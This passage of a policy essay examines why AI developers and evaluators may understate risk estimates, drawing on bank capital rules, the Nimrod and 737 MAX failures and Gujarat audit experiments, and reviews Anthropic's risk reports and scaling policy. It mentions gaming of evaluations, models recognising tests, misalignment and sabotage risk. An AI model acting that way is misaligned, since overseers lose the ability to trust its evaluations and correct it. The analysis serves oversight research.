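An AI team that reruns a test until the model scores below a threshold is doing much the same thing. The number of attempts reveals the practice, so a reviewer should ask for a log of every run.

### Floors and caps

Regulators have responded by giving less weight to banks' own figures. Basel III includes an output floor, which generally stops a bank's models from reducing its capital requirement below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. The current rule for the largest American banks is stricter. They must calculate their requirements in two ways and meet the more stringent one, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks.

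In March 2026 American regulators proposed replacing this with a single calculation. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would stop the largest banks from using their own models to set capital for credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay. In remarks published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, called this the proposal's biggest departure from the international standard and said it would mean higher capital charges than foreign banks face. The change would remove much of the incentive that Plosser and Santos studied. Some discretion might remain, though, because requirements for corporate loans would still depend on the borrower's "assessed creditworthiness".

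For trading risk, by contrast, the proposal would still let banks use their own models. Barr, a Fed governor who voted against the package, objects in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) that it has no output floor. The proposal would instead cap a bank's required capital at the standard figure. The next table compares the rules for a bank whose standard figure is 100.

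| Bank's own figure | Higher of the two | Floor at 72.5% | Standard figure as a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 130 | 130 | 100 |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 60 | 100 | 72.5 | 60 |

A floor limits how much a bank can gain by understating its risk. If its true figure is 90, it saves 17.5 by reporting 72.5 and no more by reporting less. A cap doesn't limit that gain. It removes the incentive for a bank whose true figure is 130 to report 100, though the bank would still gain by reporting less than 100, and it lets the riskiest banks hold too little capital.

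Floors also have a drawback. Once a very safe bank reaches the floor, being safer doesn't lower its capital requirement, and it may take on more risk because the requirement won't change. Regulators turned to banks' own models because the original Basel rules put the same weight on every corporate loan in good standing, whatever the borrower's finances. Nobody yet has good evidence on whether Basel III's floors make banks report more honestly, since most of the studies above use data from before the floors applied. The official forecasts are about the amount of capital. In *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the regulators expected a modest overall fall. Barr calculated that, together with changes to the Fed's stress tests, the proposals would cut the largest banks' main capital requirement by 4.8%. The rules were not yet final on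 December 1, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

Two smaller changes in the package are easier to apply to AI. The largest banks pay a surcharge that depends on how much damage their failure would do. Several of the measures used to set it are currently year-end figures, which gives banks a reason to lower them in December. The Fed would use averages over the whole year instead. It would also raise the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so that a bank would gain less by staying just below a threshold. Barr supported both ideas. An AI reviewer could likewise test models at unannounced times during development and add safeguards in several small steps instead of at one threshold.

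### How far the comparison with AI goes

Value at risk can be used to test a bank's honesty because results arrive every trading day. An AI developer that released ten major models a year would need 25 years to produce as many results as a bank does in one, and those results may include no catastrophe. Even for banks, daily results aren't enough if the worst losses are rare. Two banks can have the same value at risk and the same number of exceptions even if one loses slightly more than its estimate on a bad day and the other loses ten times as much. This is one reason the American proposal would replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. A count of minor AI incidents also doesn't show how severe a major one could be.

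Banks also share a standard measure. A 99% value at risk means the same thing at every bank, while one AI developer's "low risk" may be another's "moderate". If a regulator rejects a bank's model, the regulator can fall back on the standard formula. AI regulators have no such formula, but they could set a crude minimum for safeguards. For instance, if a new model scored higher on an agreed set of outside tests than a model already rated High, regulators could require High safeguards whatever the developer concluded. The developer would gain nothing by arguing that the new model was less dangerous, but it could still understate risks the tests didn't cover.

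Supervisors work with the largest banks all year and can ask how a model produced its figure, but banks still understated their risk. Supervision can also shrink, and Barr reports that the Fed has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%.

The size of the understatement in banking, such as the 20% estimate, is a poor guide to AI. The link between needing a low estimate and understating risk is more likely to apply. Researchers used daily results to discover that banks short of capital understated their risk, but the banks' motive didn't depend on those results. If anything, the temptation should be stronger where errors are harder to expose, as Plosser and Santos found with private companies. There is usually much less evidence about a new AI model than about a private company's debts. Reviewers should therefore examine most closely the reports of developers that are short of money, falling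 behind or without the safeguards that a higher estimate would require.

Comparing several estimates of the same risk should work for AI too, and it doesn't require waiting for a disaster. Several teams could test one model separately and submit their estimates before seeing each other's. Plosser and Santos warn that banks might respond to such comparisons by reporting what they expect other banks to report. AI evaluators could do the same, especially if a reviewer treated every outlier as a mistake. The reviewer would therefore need to ask for the evidence behind an unusual estimate before discounting it.

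## Separating the risk estimate from permission to release

Floors and minimum safeguards limit how much a developer can gain from a low estimate. A more radical remedy is to let nothing depend on the estimate. The people who assess a model would write down what they know without having to conclude that it is safe, and the decision to release it would be made separately. This follows from the result that only an approval rule that ignores a forecaster's estimate leaves the forecaster no reason to exaggerate. The drawback is that such a rule can't use the information in the estimate.

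AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes a practical version of this separation in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. A company would publish a report of all the significant evidence about its catastrophic risks, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and dangers it can't rule out. The report wouldn't have to state how high the risk is.

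### Arguing for safety

Greenblatt's first argument is that a safety case makes researchers explain why a model is safe, so they start to think like advocates. The effect is worse if the company would go ahead even without a good safety case, because the document's main use is then to make the company look good. Greenblatt accepts that people writing a risk report would still feel pressure to play down dangers, but thinks it helps to ask them for the best evidence on both sides.

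The best-known test of this argument is the loss of a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct because of a decades-old design flaw. BAE Systems had recently drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified the flaw.

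*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, didn't stop this.

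The Nimrod case supports Greenblatt's argument only in part. The people who wrote the safety case did start from the conclusion they were supposed to test. But the aircraft was already in service and nobody expected the safety case to ground it, so their complacency didn't come from the need to win approval. People that complacent could have written an equally poor risk report. We also can't tell from one accident how often safety cases mislead, since inquiries study the ones that failed.

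Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence for that view and explain away evidence against it. Designers already want to believe in their system, so Leveson thinks safety engineers are most useful when they try to show that it is unsafe. For an AI model, that would mean spending the testing budget on finding ways to make it cause harm, instead of collecting tests it passes.

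Defenders of safety cases accept the danger but think better safety cases can deal with it. In their *Assurance 2.0* proposals, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want authors to search for "defeaters", specific reasons the argument could be wrong, and answer each one. They also want someone independent to challenge the argument, and authors to state how confident they are in it. I think these are good habits, but none of them is a guarantee. Authors can pick weak objections to answer, the Nimrod's safety case was flawed despite having an independent adviser, and a stated confidence of 95% is of little use if nobody checks such figures against results.

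Renaming the document may not achieve much either. One reader replied to Redwood Research that calling it a risk report would hardly make researchers write more about extreme dangers. Haddon-Cave had earlier recommended that the armed forces call safety cases "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand, but "safety case" is still the usual name.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives this objection some support. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on harmful aims of its own, rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Someone who saw only the headings would take the section for a safety case, although it also lists limitations, such as the chance that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

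One reason to keep the burden of proof that a safety case imposes is that a developer must stop if it cannot prove safety, whereas it could carry on if it only had to report the evidence. As the case of Claude Opus 4 showed, a developer may be unable to prove either that a risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and adds that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

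Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers. But he expects that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults wouldn't be enough to make anyone act. He would let developers include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise, and have them admit when they can no longer make a convincing one. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on developers admitting something they have reason not to admit.

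### Reporting by the calendar

Greenblatt's second argument is that when a requirement can hold up a release, everyone waiting for the release wants the work done quickly, and safety staff end up doing it badly. Suppose a 100-day delay costs a developer $500 million, or $5 million a day. If a tester wants two more weeks to investigate an odd result, that would cost the developer $70 million. If the result is instead for a report due in two months, the same two weeks would cost almost nothing.

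Greenblatt therefore proposes that companies report about every three months, whether or not they have released anything. The reports would also cover internal-only models that are much more capable than the company's public ones. Greenblatt thinks most of the risk comes from internal use, since someone could steal such a model, or it could do damage, before any customer sees it. Requiring approval only for public release can give the impression that nothing before release is dangerous. It may also encourage a company to keep its best models to itself.

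The disadvantage is that a new model may be in use for weeks before a report covers it, and until then the company relies on evidence about an older model. Greenblatt thinks this is acceptable while progress is fairly gradual and companies keep a safety buffer, meaning safeguards strong enough for any model they have a reasonable chance of training in the next six months or so. If AI began to improve much faster, no company could keep such a buffer, and reports would have to come more often.

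Anthropic's experience supports the worry about rushing, but also shows that a fixed schedule helps only if it leaves enough time to do the work. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month calendar deadline, and that the extra time had made the tests better. It extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

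A developer can also exploit the timing of risk reports. Under its current rules, Anthropic must publish a report within six months of the last one, and each report has to cover only the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model introduced just after that date could wait seven months for a full report. Anthropic shortens this wait for some models by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, so a company could delay the analysis by being slow to reach it.

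### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Anthropic's policy is the fullest attempt so far to put these ideas into practice. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

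| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument about well-resourced attackers |
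| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in risk reports | Argue convincingly that the systems won't make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI that dramatically speeds up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test models for bad behaviour | Argue convincingly that neither governments nor the company's own staff could misuse the models, and that the models have no dangerous goals |

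The middle column is much less demanding than the right-hand one, especially in the last row. GovAI points out that protection against theft by state-backed hackers now appears only among the recommendations for the industry. But Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. These are not hard commitments, though the company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it is failing to meet it. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. The team may have done excellent work, or the target may have been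 somewhat easy. An easy target is less likely because Anthropic had called the goal a research problem and had only moderate confidence of success, but Anthropic also set the target and judged the result.

The biggest change was that Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It also considered defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

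Anthropic's old policy also had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI argues that keeping the pause commitment and then using this clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its marginal risk was small "even when it wasn't". The old policy therefore gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold and, if it couldn't deny that, a reason to understate how much the model added to the risk.

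The new policy deals with the second problem by requiring more openness. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. If it relies on marginal risk when the industry's total risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

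But the policy also relies on a new estimate that Anthropic could be tempted to understate, its lead over competitors. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that dramatically speeds up research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A low estimate would therefore benefit the company, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it because they can't see what rivals are building. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the policy doesn't cover what he considers the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has worse safeguards. Under the July 2026 policy, still current in December, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

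### What the risk reports have concluded

Anthropic had begun writing risk reports before it adopted the new policy. A pilot report on its models as of summer 2025 found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of their contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. It explained that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an old threshold for automating research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

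The first full risk report came out later that month and was 104 pages long. METR didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's argument about sabotage, mainly because Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to carry out a catastrophic plan unnoticed. But he doubted that Anthropic would stop accepting the argument at the same point he would.

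He also objected that Anthropic had left out cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google both track, and suggested that future reports explain why they omit particular risks. Such omissions can make a report understate the total risk even if it is candid about every danger it covers. His objection became stronger about six months later, when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating for cyberattack risk.

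In its second report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy.

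In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These reports are mildly encouraging because they show a developer raising its own estimates and admitting to an embarrassing failure, as Greenblatt would hope. But Anthropic has never rated any of these risks above "low", so nobody knows whether it would publish a really damaging conclusion.

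### A threshold declared without a pause

Anthropic's behaviour in November 2026 is a better test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, shortly before selling shares to the public, the company amended its prospectus to announce that it had met the threshold for automated research. The threshold is met when AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

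Under the old policy, a very similar declaration could have led to a long pause. Once that was no longer a risk, Anthropic made the declaration based on a forecast, though it could have waited for firmer evidence. This is the strongest evidence I know of that a developer is more willing to give a high risk estimate when the estimate has smaller consequences.

There are other explanations. American law makes a company liable to investors for material falsehoods and omissions in a prospectus, which gives it a strong reason to disclose too much. Many investors would also see faster research as an advantage. And if METR's suspicion was right, Anthropic still took months to declare that it had crossed the threshold. The company had revised the definition in April and again in July, when it excluded cases where AI only kept overall progress from slowing. Anthropic explained that the threshold had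 proved difficult to define, which is believable, but it was also about to reach the threshold it was revising.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner rightly notes that both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model, while the prospectus contains a forecast about the company's research as a whole. But someone who read only the system card published with the release would have been more reassured. This is a good argument for company-wide reports, since a developer can make dangerous progress without any one model meeting a threshold.

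### An estimate with no consequences

The most serious objection to this separation is that an honest risk estimate protects nobody if the developer releases the model anyway. Mowshowitz thinks the most important thing missing from Anthropic's new policy is a requirement that could block a release. Anthropic promises to make strong arguments that its models are safe, but it also decides whether those arguments are strong. He doesn't expect the need for such arguments to block many releases at other companies either, and thinks that a company whose release was blocked would probably have held the model back anyway.

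Suppose four of a developer's next ten models are dangerous. With a strict gate, the developer admits that one is dangerous and hides the danger of the other three, so the gate stops only one and the public doesn't know about the danger of the rest. With risk reports alone, the developer admits that all four are dangerous and releases them all. The reports do more good than the gate only if governments, customers or the developer use them to prevent more harm than the gate would have prevented by stopping that one model.

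Such a response may be unlikely. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to act. Withdrawing its best product costs a company a lot of money, so when a company publishes an alarming report and keeps selling, people may reasonably wonder how worried it is.

GovAI was less troubled by the change than it might have been, partly because it already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic would never have paused, the old commitment distorted its risk estimates without protecting anyone, and the company was right to drop it. But Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that the commitment had some force, since staff would have felt little pressure to stay below a threshold if they had been sure the company would ignore it. Dropping the commitment therefore probably made the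 estimates more honest but left the public somewhat less protected.

Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, as GovAI observes. Its policy requires an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models past the research threshold. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so for the August report. Anthropic has invited outside reviews anyway, and in October it began giving METR employee-like access. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

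A regulator could require approval before release without basing it on the developer's own risk estimate. It could base approval on outside tests or on whether particular safeguards are in place, and use the developer's report only to decide what to examine next. It could also forbid a release if the developer's last full report is more than, say, four months old, whatever that report concluded. The developer would then have to keep its reports up to date, but making them reassuring would not help it get approval. However, developers would try to influence the outside tests, and a developer whose report was about to expire would be in a hurry again.

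### The incentives that remain

Removing the gate greatly reduces V, the value of avoiding the consequences of an honest report, but does not eliminate it. Suppose an alarming report would no longer cost a developer $500 million in delay, but would still cost $50 million in lost customers and legal trouble. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter understatement falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, which is still a thousand times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53.

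Disclosing risk can still hurt a developer's reputation. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that on November 18, days after Anthropic declared its research threshold met, the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself. The signatories included the writer Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. The critics had every right to object to Anthropic's research, but other developers may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about how fast their own research is going.

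Liability may also lead developers to describe a danger vaguely or avoid investigating it. If a model later hurts someone, an honest report of the danger could help the victim's lawyers show that the developer knew about it. Greenblatt expects that companies might not look for damaging evidence under either system, though he thinks a focus on safety cases makes this more likely. An alarming report can also persuade legislators to impose stricter rules, so developers still face the ratchet effect even when the report doesn't affect the next release.

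Anthropic's own arrangement also separates the risk estimate from the release decision less than it seems to. The executives who decide on release also give final approval to the experts' risk report. An executive who wants to release a model can still prefer a report that makes the decision easy to defend, and the experts know that the executives will read their draft. Anthropic could fix this by letting the experts publish their estimate without executive approval and letting the executives add a written reply.

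## Who checks the estimate and who pays the checker

Even if a developer's experts could publish a risk estimate without executive approval, they would still work for the developer. An outsider could check the estimate, but would have little independence if the developer chose them, paid them and decided whether to invite them back. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the usual arrangement there with a more independent one.

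### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and smoke. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

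Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010, using 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants, where they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to these plants to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the worst quarter earned 35,000.

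Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated measurements at plants in both groups, which showed how far the auditors' figures were from the truth.

| Measure | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

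Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, as theory predicts for AI risk estimates near a threshold. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest. This is encouraging for AI, where it would be hard to replace the few people who know how to test for dangerous abilities.

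The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants put less into the water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above them. It did use those penalties, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of these plants. Better audits of AI models might change developers' behaviour much less if nobody had the power to act on the results.

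### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Still, Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution at these plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. Something else could have changed then, but the timing suggests that the pay made auditors more truthful. The repeat measurements may also have helped, since auditors in the usual system reported more accurately after the engineers had rechecked one of their plants.

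Higher pay alone is a less likely explanation, because the firms that worked in both groups had the extra money available in both. An earlier study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires also found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

Copying only one of the changes would be risky. If plants still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would win more business even with some rechecking. If nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even an honest auditor couldn't do the work. Gujarat had already required plants to change auditors every three years, as reformers often suggest for company accounts, and false reports were still common.

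### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on people even less independent than Gujarat's auditors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some employees of manufacturers check designs on its behalf. Boeing continued to pay its "authorized representatives" while they represented the FAA.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. The company allowed MCAS to act on data from a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know the software existed.

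The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes four cases in which Boeing's representatives failed to act in the FAA's interests:

- In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan not to emphasise MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that doing so would raise costs and bring "a greater certification and training impact".
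- Four representatives knew about a simulator test in 2012 in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The investigators found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.
- In 2016, a representative asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. Both things happened in the crashes. Boeing didn't properly address the concerns, and the representative didn't take them to the FAA.
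- Another representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft whose warning about disagreeing sensors didn't work, and took no action to inform the FAA.

The 2013 case closely resembles a developer's choice at a capability threshold. A less alarming description of MCAS meant less scrutiny and less expensive training. Boeing also didn't class the software as safety-critical. Doing so would have made the FAA examine it more closely.

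In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. But some of the failures could have happened without pressure, because Boeing had no duty to give the FAA the simulator result. The committee's staff argue that it should have been required to. An AI regulator could likewise require anyone who checks a model on its behalf to report any serious doubt about safety, whether or not a specific rule covers it.

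Democratic staff wrote the House report, but other inquiries reached similar conclusions. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system didn't make representatives independent enough. *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that the auditors found cases in which an engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions even while the FAA was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again.

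The most uncomfortable finding for AI is that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. That is worth doing, but a similar review of the 737 MAX's certification might well have found nothing wrong.

Government employees weren't a reliable safeguard either. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents thought the agency wouldn't address safety concerns. Still, the FAA had an excellent safety record before these crashes, so delegation doesn't always fail. But delegation in aviation had the support of decades of experience and detailed engineering standards, which AI lacks.

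### Outside reviews of AI models today

News From The States (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes fast-growing demand for AI evaluators and reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. For now, most outside reviews of risk assessments depend on the developer's cooperation.

Under Anthropic's policy, the company consults its board and then chooses reviewers for its risk reports, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their managers can have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic also says that reviewers' success shouldn't depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. That is a weak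 test, since an organisation that got 90% of its income from AI companies might still pass it. The policy doesn't specify who pays for a review.

Reviewers receive the risk report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they can criticise the report and the company's conduct. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. This is an improvement, because ordinary readers can't see the redacted text and so can't judge whether it should have been removed.

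The formal review comes too late to influence the decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They approve the report before Anthropic sends it to the board and the Trust, and reviewers receive it within a week of that. Anthropic does usually ask trusted outsiders for comments on the draft. The rules guarantee reviewers only a report and some time for questions, and a reviewer who can't test the model may never discover that the testing behind a well-written report was weak.

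Review is compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on models past the research threshold, so an estimate that puts a model below the threshold also exempts its report from this requirement. Anthropic's November declaration concerned its research as a whole, not Claude Mythos 5.2, so whether its next report needs a compulsory review could depend on whether that declaration counts. The Trust can solve this by routinely requesting a review of every report. A request then wouldn't look like an accusation, and Anthropic would gain nothing by keeping a model below the threshold.

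METR's published reviews suggest that an organisation can depend on a developer for access and still criticise it. METR has found fault with Anthropic's methods and with the support for Anthropic's conclusions. It has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access and computing credits. But METR has agreed each time that the risk was low, so its criticisms have had little consequence for Anthropic. Its independence would be tested more if it concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a model. Readers would also struggle to judge such a dispute if Anthropic redacted the best evidence, as it did in METR's October assessment.

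Government institutes don't need developers' fees, but they do need developers to give them access and time. The UK AI Security Institute hadn't finished testing GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI released it. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has served as the federal government's "voluntary testing ground", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. When testing is voluntary, the tester can warn the public but can't make a developer delay a release until the tests are finished.

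### What reviewers have to gain or lose

An evaluator can understate a risk for the same reason that a developer does. Suppose an evaluation firm earns a profit of $1 million a year from one developer, and expects to keep the work for five more years if its reports are lenient and to lose it if they are harsh. Leniency is worth $5 million to the firm. If the chance of exposure is 5%, exposure has to cost the firm more than $100 million to deter leniency, which is probably more than the firm is worth. If a regulator instead assigned the firm and fixed its fee, the firm would gain nothing from leniency, and even a small chance of exposure would make honesty the better choice.

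Credit ratings offer some evidence that repeat business matters. According to Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies. The companies paid one agency, while investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Anthropic's proposed federal legislation deals with only part of this problem. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". This would forbid a bonus for a good report, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee may still hope for another contract next year. Congress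 could fix this by having developers pay into a common fund and letting the Commerce Department assign the evaluators.

Such a fund would be cheap compared with the money at stake in the decisions it would inform. If a full evaluation costs $5 million, checking ten models a year and repeating the work on two of them would cost $60 million. That is about an eighth of the $500 million that a single delay costs a developer in the earlier examples. If each evaluation had a one-in-five chance of being repeated, an evaluator who did ten would have an 89% chance of having at least one repeated.

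Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would need more care than the same approach did in Gujarat. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same instrument should get similar readings, but two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. If their pay depended on agreement, they might copy each other. A regulator could instead reduce an evaluator's pay only when a repeat test of the same model on the same tasks revealed substantially more ability than the evaluator had reported. This would give evaluators a good reason to try hard without giving them a reason to hide a surprisingly high score.

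Evaluators would also be harder to assign at random. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer organisations have the skill and security to test a frontier model for biological dangers. Random assignment does little if only two can do the job, though a common fund would still stop developers from rewarding them for leniency.

Dependence on access can distort a review even when the developer doesn't pay the reviewer. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that academic researchers rely on companies for computing power, and that this shapes which questions they ask. A researcher might answer every question honestly but avoid the one most likely to end the partnership. This is hard to detect because the published work can be accurate. A legal right to test models would help, since evaluators wouldn't have to stay on good terms with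 the developer to keep working.

Reviewers can also be too cautious. An official who approves a model that causes a disaster may lose their career, while few people will ever hear that the official delayed a safe model for no good reason. Such an official will tend to demand more tests than the public would want. The extra testing is wasteful, and it also increases the burden that a high risk estimate places on the developer, which gives the developer more reason to understate the next one.

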